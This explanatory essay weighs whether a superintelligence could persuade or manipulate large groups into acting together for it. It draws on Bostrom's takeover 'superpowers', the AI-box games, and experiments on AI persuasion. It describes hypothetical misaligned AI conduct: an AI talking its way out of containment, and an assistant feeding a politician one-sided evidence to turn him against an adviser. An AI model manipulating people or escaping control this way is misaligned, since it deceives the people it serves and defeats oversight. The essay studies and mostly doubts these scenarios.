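# Could a superintelligence manipulate large groups of people into acting together?

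## What is the claim, and what would it require?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Such systems are still hypothetical, and The Washington Times (2025) used the term for "theoretical" systems. In some accounts of how a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, it persuades people to act for it in the physical world, perhaps a few at first and a great many later. *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an entry on TakeOverBench, a website about AI takeover scenarios, describes an AI that relies on communication, social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or doing favours) and long-term planning.

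Whether a superintelligence could do this depends on how far words can change people's minds, and on whether a large number of people, once persuaded, would act together. These two questions are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the scenario sound much more plausible.

The word "superintelligence" recently gained a second meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so in a recent US government document it may refer to ordinary software. The takeover scenarios use the word in its older sense.

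### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion a little more narrowly, as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and does not require that anyone intended the change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came to think that the model was sentient, and he went public after his supervisor put him on leave. Google did not intend LaMDA to convince him of anything. The case involved only one person and no plan, but he did act, somewhat to his own detriment.

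Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, who thinks manipulation can be good when it serves good ends, such as getting people to eat better. Under the definition used here, influence with good ends is still manipulation if it deceives people or bypasses their judgement.

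Superpersuasion is persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses "persuasion" broadly to include manipulation, deception, capturing attention, building relationships and reshaping common knowledge (what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows). This broad definition seems right for takeover scenarios, because an AI seeking power would have no reason to confine itself to honest argument. Some writers also count bribery and blackmail as superpersuasion, which makes their claims easier to defend but less interesting.

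Paying people is trade, threatening them is coercion, and giving them orders they already accept as binding is command. In daily life people often combine these with persuasion. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* points out that much of what passes for persuasive skill is exchange: an employer can offer money and a high-status position, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, but intelligence alone supplies none of these. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, whose scheme Burtell and Woodside adopt, include the ability to offer incentives among the things that make a communicator effective.

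The distinction is still worth keeping. If an AI stole a billion dollars and hired a construction firm, that would be alarming, but it would show little about the power of words, because the firm would organise its workers through payroll, contracts and foremen.

Coordinated action means many people doing different things over time that fit together to produce one result. Running a shipyard requires it every day. Getting a million people to vote for the same candidate requires little of it, since each person does the same small thing once, alone.

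### The claim at its strongest

A system without a body can write software, break into computers and move money over a network, but it cannot pour concrete or carry a parcel across a border. Until there are enough robots for such work, it needs people. People change jobs, give away savings and go to war partly because of what others tell them. A superintelligence would be better with words than anyone and could hold a private conversation with each of several million people at the same time, so it could raise a workforce or an army by talking to them.

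*levels of superpersuasion* calls this one of the few ways in which a non-embodied AI could start causing harm in the physical world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly suggests that an AI that cannot yet do things in the world by itself might persuade people to do them for it, but doubts that present systems persuade many people outside experiments. Burtell and Woodside add that ideas have usually spread from person to person, whereas a system that addressed millions directly might quickly produce a mass change of opinion.

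The best-known early version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
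- social manipulation, for escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action it wants
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for making money to spend on the takeover

Bostrom called an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with that level of skill in social manipulation would be better at it than all the world's advertisers, political parties and churches put together. He also thought an AI could use one strong skill to gain others, so an AI good at AI research might build itself social skills it had lacked.

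The workforce scenario needs a combination of abilities that the list treats separately. Persuading people falls under social manipulation, long-term planning under strategizing, and the means to pay anyone under economic productivity. An AI that was skilled only at persuasion would be in a weaker position than the scenario suggests. If it had all six abilities, it would not be relying on persuasion alone.

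In a review of the book that the reading group quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the more basic assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that gave humans their dominance. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. A superintelligence could still be powerful, but the claim that it could direct us because it is smarter than us needs its own argument.

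Two heads of AI companies have since publicly raised concerns about persuasion. One of them, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, posted in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", with possibly very strange outcomes (reported for Fox News by Lee, 2023, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The prediction was still open in October 2026, when Linch's best guess was that AI persuasion, broadly construed, was somewhere between the median human and the median professional, with laboratory results pointing to the upper end and visible effects in the world pointing lower.

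Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted on October 19, 2026: "So many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". He added that he might be one of them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) explains that the term comes from gaming, where it means beating an opponent with a single attack. It also notes that Musk named no system with this ability and offered no evidence that one exists.

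Neither post mentions groups. Musk describes one system overwhelming one person, and doing that to a million people separately would not make them act together unless something coordinated them. Altman's later account also leaves out coordination. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he worried most about AI models taking over by accident. In his scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which subtly convinces people of something without intending to. A great many people could then share an opinion without anyone having a plan to act on it.

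### Five steps

To get a large group working for it by persuasion, an AI would have to do five things.

1. **Reach people.** It needs a channel to them and some of their attention. Tadepalli locates much of the real-world difficulty here: the subjects of an experiment have signed up to listen, while a political canvasser has to get a foot in the door.
2. **Change their minds.** This is what most people mean by persuasion. Hovland's scheme makes success depend on the speaker's trustworthiness, on the content and on what the audience already wants.
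3. **Get them to act.** Hovland distinguished an opinion, the answer a person usually gives to a particular question, from an attitude, the person's inclination to approach or avoid something. Burtell and Woodside think attitudes lie closer to what people really do. An AI could shift a good many opinions and see very little behaviour change.
4. **Fit their actions together.** Different people have to do different things, in a workable order, and the results have to join up.
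5. **Keep them at it.** Hovland's group warned that a person may seem persuaded and show no lasting change in behaviour. A long project needs the change to last in most of its members at the same time.

Persuading people to act doesn't guarantee that they will do what the persuader wanted. Burtell and Woodside cite Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* as a caution. Sinclair wrote it to increase support for socialism, but the public responded by demanding food safety standards. That is a respectable outcome for a writer, but an AI that needs people to build one specific thing would gain little if they pursued a different goal.

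The scenario needs all five steps, so it can't be more likely than the least likely step, however good the AI is at the others. In a hypothetical example, an AI needs 10,000 people to build and then run an industrial facility, over three years in total. It succeeds completely at the second step, so all 10,000 sincerely believe that the facility should exist. It has no money for wages and no authority to give orders, since those would be trade and command.

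On Monday morning most of the 10,000 go to their usual jobs. They have rent to pay. Some think the site can manage without them. Others would gladly go if they were sure the rest would turn up, but they aren't.

Suppose everyone the AI recruits to build the facility does show up. It chose them because they were open to its arguments, so they may not have the skills the work requires, such as welding. The foundations have to go in before the steel and the steel before the cabling, so a crew that arrives three weeks early has to be fed while it waits. Two engineers who both want the facility built can still disagree about where the cooling water should come from, and someone has to settle the dispute in a way the loser will accept.

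The AI would also have to hold the group together for three years. If 2% of members leave each month and nobody replaces them, about 4,800 of the 10,000 remain at the end. At 5% a month, about 1,600 remain. To finish with 9,000, the AI has to keep the monthly loss to about 0.3%, despite illness, quarrels, boredom, family trouble and gossip from the neighbours.

The AI could try to hold a working group together by phoning every worker every evening, which no human leader of 10,000 people has ever managed, and by recruiting replacements for those who leave. This is plausible, but an experiment that measures opinions after a ten-minute conversation can't confirm that it would work.

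### The sceptic's claim

The sceptic holds that groups rarely stay together for long, even when their members share a goal, so an AI could persuade everyone it talks to and still fail to keep them acting together. Cowen raised a different doubt with Altman, that people are hard to persuade in the first place.

Altman came close to this view elsewhere in the interview, when he said of conspiracy theories that a massive government cover-up would take a level of competence he rarely ascribes to people. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion made a similar point about humanity, which has failed to limit its carbon dioxide emissions enough to avert likely major climate impacts. The climate example is weaker support than it looks, because the countries involved want different things as well as failing to act together.

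Hospitals, armies and car factories keep thousands of people working together for decades, so the sceptic's claim is false without qualification. A better version says that these organisations rely on wages, contracts, ranks, routines and trust that took years to build, and mostly don't need anyone to be convinced of very much. Many people who make cars, for example, have no strong feelings about cars. If that is right, large projects are not usually held back by a lack of conviction, and an AI that could convince any number of people would still lack most of what it needed.

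Someone who takes the takeover scenario seriously can answer that running an organisation is a cognitive task, and a superintelligence would by definition be better at it than any manager. A small precedent is Meta's program Cicero, which in 2022 played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and plan their moves around one another. Burtell and Woodside report that it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 humans, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Cicero had to deal with other players through messages, but only within the rules of a game they had all chosen to play. *levels of superpersuasion* goes further, suggesting that an AI might gain a great deal of power by running a company or a government very well, without being remarkably good at pure persuasion. That may be so, but an AI in that position would have the authority to give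 orders and a budget to spend.

The same essay also describes a system as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders, working on huge numbers of people individually. It says that coordinating them would take only "some steering" to keep everyone pointed at the same goal. Most of the disagreement is about what that steering would have to involve. If joint work fails mainly because human organisers are bad at planning and at knowing their people, greater intelligence should help a lot. It should help much less if the work fails because of what members would have to give up, what they expect the others to do, and whom they trust. This matters only for plans that need many people, not for one that needs a single laboratory technician for an afternoon.

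## How persuasive could words alone become?

The sceptic granted that an AI could persuade everyone it talked to, which is a large concession. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the dispute is mostly about where the limits on persuasion come from. A more intelligent persuader could overcome limits that come from the persuader's own ability, but intelligence may not help much if the limits come from the listener or the situation.

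### A scale of persuasive ability

People who argue about superpersuasion often mean different things by it, such as the skill of a very good salesman or something like mind control. To sort this out, one essayist proposed a scale of six levels and gave reasons for and against expecting AI to reach each one.

At the lowest level, an AI is less persuasive than an ordinary person. It can convince people of a well-supported idea by explaining it, but it is worse than a friend or a decent salesman at getting them to do things. The essayist thinks AI has already reached this level. It might get stuck there because people know they are talking to a machine. Early cinema audiences crouched in their seats when a filmed train came towards them, but better films never sent anyone running for the exits, because people knew they were watching a film. Similarly, a mother can get her son to send flowers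 on Mother's Day partly because she will be sad if he doesn't, but he can close the laptop on a chatbot that nags him.

The second level of persuasiveness is that of an ordinary human who really wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership. Most people spend no more than about 1% of their time learning to persuade, so a system with expert training could make up for some of its handicaps. The argument against this is that the system has little to offer in exchange.

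An AI at the third level would match the most persuasive people in history and could get someone to devote their life to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen. A few humans seem to have done this, so it is possible in principle. The essayist suspects these people owed a lot of their influence to their circumstances and to having their posters on every street corner.

The fourth level applies the same skill to many people, using whatever each person finds most convincing. Religious texts and manifestos have moved large numbers of people with hardly any tailoring, so a tailored version might do more. But advertisers and political movements already divide their audiences into types, and the essayist doubts that tailoring to individuals instead of about a hundred types would add much. The AI would also need access to all those people, which somebody could restrict.

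At the fifth level, which the essayist calls hypnotic, an AI could get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible. Human hypnosis supports this idea only modestly. It needs a suggestible subject in the right setting, it generally can't make people harm themselves or others, and it may amount to people playing along. Hypnotizing someone may be like selling them a car, which is close to impossible if they don't want one.

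The top level is arbitrary control, where, for example, the AI plays a noise like a dial-up modem and the listener's arm moves an inch to the left. If a body can perform an action, some brain state must be able to produce it. AI models have a weakness of this kind, since someone who knows a model's internals can build an innocent-looking input that forces a particular output. Scientists have also triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and shine light on the exposed brain. A seizure is also much cruder than walking across a room and picking something up.

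The essayist would be surprised if anything above the fourth level were possible. But an AI at the fourth level would already have all the persuasive power that the takeover scenario requires, so showing that mind control is impossible would not be enough to rule that scenario out.

### Arguments for a ceiling

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that there are limits to what words can make people do, however good the words are. He was confident that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself.

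Caplan is very probably right, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed. But he chose an extremely short message and one of the acts that people resist most. An AI recruiting builders could talk to them for months, and it would be asking them to do something people already do for a wage. His example counts against arbitrary control but hardly against the lower levels of the scale.

Later in the interview Caplan made an argument more relevant to raising an army. He thinks people in rich countries love life too much to die for almost anything, and that people elsewhere will become like this as they get richer. If so, what an AI could talk people into would depend partly on how well they live. This would limit requests to risk death, but it wouldn't affect most construction projects.

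Another argument is that words alone give an AI too few ways to influence people. The essayist likens an AI that has only words to a superhuman chess engine that plays with half its pieces and loses to a mediocre player. Intelligence can't always make up for a lack of moves, and an AI limited to 500 words would struggle to talk anyone into a murder. But how far this applies depends on how much the AI can say. Someone who talks with an assistant for half an hour a day, at a combined 150 words a minute, exchanges about 1.6 million words with it in a year, roughly the length of eighteen novels.

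Having little to offer people seems a more serious handicap. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the things besides intelligence that help people gain power, and points out that AI systems may not have them. An AI can offer good advice and perhaps a kind of company. But an AI that has only words can't pay someone's rent, and this matters more the longer the job lasts.

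Some doubts about manipulation come from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend predictions only a little. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of useful prediction. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Single neurons can behave chaotically too, but it is an open question how far whole brains do. If they do, even a superintelligence couldn't work out from a transcript exactly what a person would do next month.

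This argument is good against arbitrary control but fairly weak against ordinary persuasion. A salesman says something, watches the customer's face and adjusts, without having to predict the whole conversation. Averages can also be predictable when individuals are not, and an AI seeking 10,000 recruits may not need any particular people.

The last argument is evolutionary. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) reasons that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find. As evidence, she mentions MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research, which had little success, although her impression is that the CIA didn't run it very carefully. She also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and she would expect more to switch if brief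 exposure to the right message could convert people.

Barnes applies the argument only to short interactions with people the listener doesn't trust. The restriction matters because someone who resisted all influence couldn't learn from parents or friends. Evolution may have left us fairly well defended against a stranger's pitch but much less against a friend's advice.

People can also develop new defences. Grace calls the room to improve on human performance "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has none, because the best humans already play perfectly. She describes a world with little headroom, in which people soon develop much better "immune responses" to much better advertisements. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that will matter, but calls the question open. An immune response also takes time, and it can't start until somebody notices that something is wrong.

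### Arguments against a ceiling

Human persuaders have limited time with each person. A canvasser gets a few minutes on the doorstep, while a spouse gets years. Barnes thinks friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do, although good data are hard to find. An AI could give millions of people that much time at once. She suggests that its influence may be best compared to that of an opinionated and charismatic spouse. That would be a large effect even if the AI were no more persuasive than a human at any given moment of conversation.

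Barnes also tried to define highly competent persuasion. Someone warns a person that they are about to talk to an AI that can produce realistic fake videos and may be trying to manipulate them. The person then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and that this trust lasts for the next few days. A few days may be enough, because the AI only needs the person to come back before the effect wears off.

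She gave a 15% chance that this would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, assuming about $100 million of dedicated work. She gave 30% each to two milder possibilities: a companion with the influence of a charismatic partner, and an assistant that people trust above their friends on many questions and allow to filter their news. She called these "very made-up numbers". They are also partly guesses about timing, so a low figure could mean that she expected strategic planning to come first, not that she thought persuasion was hard.

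The assistant is the more worrying case. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, argues that it will usually be in people's interest to believe a capable AI, which makes it unlike a salesman. The post imagines a politician whose AI has been right many times. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents send angry emails, but much of this evidence comes from the same AI or has passed through it. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI gives him the weakest it can find.

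In this story, the politician behaves reasonably, given what he can see. No single message has to be brilliant, and the AI could do much of the persuading without an outright lie, by choosing what to show. That makes the story the best argument against a low limit on how persuasive words could become.

The scenario also assumes that training AIs to do what people want is hard, that different AIs collude and that nobody has taken precautions. The post suggests some precautions, such as keeping the government's AIs from sharing a huge memory and placing rival AIs where they can catch one another's lies. A simpler obstacle is that the adviser can walk into the office and defend himself. The post replies that people are bad at giving up false beliefs, and cites the tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. But they had an obvious financial reason to do so, which makes them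 a poor guide to a politician who wants to know whether his adviser is loyal. Still, one person's correction might not count for much against a month of apparently independent evidence.

The post expects such an AI to get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but doesn't expect it to convince them that 1+1=3.

Any one preacher or cult leader fails to persuade most people, but perhaps most people are susceptible to somebody. An AI that could imitate all of these persuaders, and choose the right one for each listener, would then be more persuasive than any of them. How much more depends on how much their audiences overlap. For example, an AI using twenty styles of persuasion that each work on 5% of people could persuade everyone if the audiences don't overlap, but only 5% if all twenty styles work on the same credulous people.

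Deception counts as persuasion because it works through words. Defenders of superpersuasion sometimes argue that bribery and blackmail count too, but bribery is trade and blackmail is coercion, so neither shows how far talking alone can go.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be dangerous, tried to settle part of this dispute through role-play. People kept telling him that developers could seal a dangerous AI inside a computer and let it communicate with its operators only by text. He thought it would persuade them to release it. In 2002 he played the AI against two people who said they couldn't imagine what would make them let it out.

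Yudkowsky and the other player, the gatekeeper, met in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Those games had few agreed rules, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. Under it, the gatekeeper can argue, refuse to argue or drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player can't offer real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. Yudkowsky wrote that he had kept to these limits on the AI player in both games.

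He won both. Yudkowsky recalled in an email that the game with the second gatekeeper, David McFadzean, ran into overtime and lasted around four hours. He later played three more, after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Other people have played since, including Tuxedage, who described a win for the AI as "the exception rather than the norm" in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

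Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, the 95% confidence interval for Yudkowsky's success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. But they were far from random, because the first two cared enough about the subject to argue over it, and Yudkowsky thought the later three were mostly curious.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that readers couldn't look at the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair worry, but the secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to a good argument, to emotional pressure or to something peculiar to the game. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

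It isn't clear whether the games should raise or lower our estimate of how persuasive a superintelligence could be. A gatekeeper loses only $10 by releasing a man from an imaginary box, and a real guard would have far more to lose. But a superintelligence should also be a much better talker than Yudkowsky. The essayist behind the six-level scale points out that prisons hold human-level intelligences all the time, and that prisoners generally don't talk their way out. But prisons don't leave the decision to one guard, as the game did. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be more relevant to persuading groups.

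### How would an AI learn what works?

An AI that was not already superhumanly persuasive might become so through practice. Practice works very well in chess because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result, but persuasion gives much worse feedback.

Suppose an AI wants to know which of two messages is more convincing. It shows each message to a separate group, then asks everyone how far they agree with some claim, on a scale from 0 to 100. One message really is better, by one point on average. People's answers vary a lot for other reasons, so assume a standard deviation of 25 points. If the AI accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one, the number of people it needs in each group is

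n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 25 is the variation among people, and the 1 is the difference the AI is looking for. The AI therefore needs about 19,600 people to detect a one-point difference. Because the difference is squared, detecting half a point would take four times as many people, while detecting five points would take only about 780.

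Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. That is enough for about 1,500 comparisons of this size, which would be a huge research programme for a political campaign but little data for a machine that learns by trial and error.

The AI could use fewer people per comparison by asking for their opinions before as well as after it tries to persuade them. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, it needs only about 1,900 people per group. It also doesn't have to be sure of each comparison, since it can make many small, uncertain adjustments and let the errors average out. An AI with ten million daily users could run about 500 of the full-sized comparisons every day, if it could tell what its users believed. So the calculation shows that this kind of learning is slow and requires many people, not that it is impossible.

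Choosing what to measure is harder. Barnes warns that opinions given straight after a chat are a poor signal, because the effect may fade and people don't always say what they believe. Follow-up surveys would help, but even a superintelligence would have to wait two years to find out which message keeps someone working on a project for that long.

The AI might try to get round this by practising on simulated listeners, models of people built from their writing and past conversations. Simulated trials need no volunteers and take seconds, so the AI could test a million messages overnight. But the simulation's errors have to be smaller than the differences it is meant to find. If its estimates are typically off by three points, a message that scores one point higher in the simulation could easily do worse with real people. Picking the best of a million messages makes this problem worse, because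 the winner is likely to be one that the simulation overrates. The AI would have to check its results on real people, which again takes volunteers and time, although it could still save a lot of work by using a moderately good simulation to discard the bad messages first.

A superintelligence might understand people well enough to need few trials of either kind. It could learn from the plentiful writing about what changed people's minds. A joint project would still be harder to simulate than a conversation, because whether one person takes part depends partly on whether they expect the others to, so the AI would have to model all of them together.

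## How far do AI systems change minds in experiments?

Experiments on tens of thousands of people have tested how persuasive existing AI systems are. Most follow the same plan. A participant rates how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, has a text conversation with an AI that tries to persuade them, and then rates the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. If people who talked to the persuasive AI average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is ten points.

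### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison between AI and skilled humans. Kobi Hackenburg led this study and two other large studies of AI persuasion. He did this work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments were about ten British policy questions. Participants typically talked for 14 minutes with either a human or one of several leading AI models, without being told which.

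To give the humans a fair chance, the team ran a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to persuade others, and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically had around 10,000 canvassing conversations.

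The AI systems beat every group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, studying their old conversations and looking up what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each debater and layperson was, and the best of them was still four points behind the average AI. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

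The text format still favored the AI. A canvasser who is good at persuading people on a doorstep isn't necessarily good at typing to a stranger. The software also stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Being seen and heard might help them, though Hackenburg and colleagues point to other research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

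In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### Why the AI won

In the policy conversations, the debaters wrote messages of about 54 words and took around 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and keep its messages about as short, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

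The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The AI made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when held to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood. The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from presenting more material.

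The number of claims doesn't fully explain the coached debaters' results. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive than each of the AI's, or the debaters were doing something else that worked. Slowing the AI also changed the length, pace and content of its messages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Making more claims is still probably the main reason for the AI's lead.

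Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

If this is how AI persuades, one limit is the reader's time. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about four points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate continued, another ten points would take more than 500 claims, which would take about two hours to read at the AI's usual length per claim. Writing faster would therefore soon stop helping a superintelligence. It might choose much better claims, but nobody knows how much that would help.

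### Size, training and personal details

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others, testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, ten more points would take about two million times as much computing power. This is a crude way to forecast how persuasive a superintelligence would be, since it might differ from today's models in more than size, but the finding gives little support to the idea that persuasiveness automatically rises sharply as models grow.

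Later training made more difference. The effects of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had trained them differently after that initial stage. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. This instruction worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

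The team also tried to teach AI systems persuasion from experience. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had the AI draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. This made two openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The most advanced models gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think a better version of the method could do more, since theirs only chose among replies written under the same instructions. Still, the systems learned from conversations with real people and did not show anything like the runaway improvement of chess programs.

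In the 19-model study, tailoring arguments to the listener made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising them added more than one point. Two smaller studies found similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for GPT-4 messages written for a particular person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either personalised or interactive messages over a generic one. The 19-model study, however, found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and its result on interaction is more convincing because the study was much larger.

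These results count against the idea that an AI can persuade people by finding the perfect words for each of them. But the AI in the 19-model study had only a participant's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that someone has confided in for a year would have far more information, and nobody has tested whether that would make it more persuasive.

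When the researchers combined everything that worked, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims made with this combination were inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of saying so much, because when the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### What was left after ten months

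In September 2026 the researchers who had compared AI with debaters and canvassers collected new ratings from 2,782 people who had taken part in the policy experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points.

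About four and a half months after the original conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people from the donation experiment another £1. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more than the control group.

The team published a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so the follow-up deserves a little more caution. It does answer a common objection to persuasion experiments, that participants just say what they think the researchers want to hear, since few people would still be doing that ten months later.

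Much of the loss probably comes early. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An AI that needs people for three years would therefore have to keep talking to them. If it talked to someone every month, each conversation added 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next, the effect would settle at about 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before it. Nobody has tested this, and the calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first. That seems generous, since the AI would be running out of new things to say, but someone who talks to an AI every month may also come to trust it more.

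### Elections, and the older studies

People may be unusually easy to persuade on policy questions, because many have never thought hard about them. Lin and colleagues tested a harder case, support for presidential candidates, in experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that these conversations moved support by around two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

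In about six minutes, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. The pro-Trump AI had a smaller effect, moving Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now. The website also reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

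Americans may have changed their minds so little because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this guess, since the effect there again reached double figures. If so, people become harder to persuade as they learn more about a subject, and an AI promoting an unfamiliar project would have an advantage until somebody started arguing against it.

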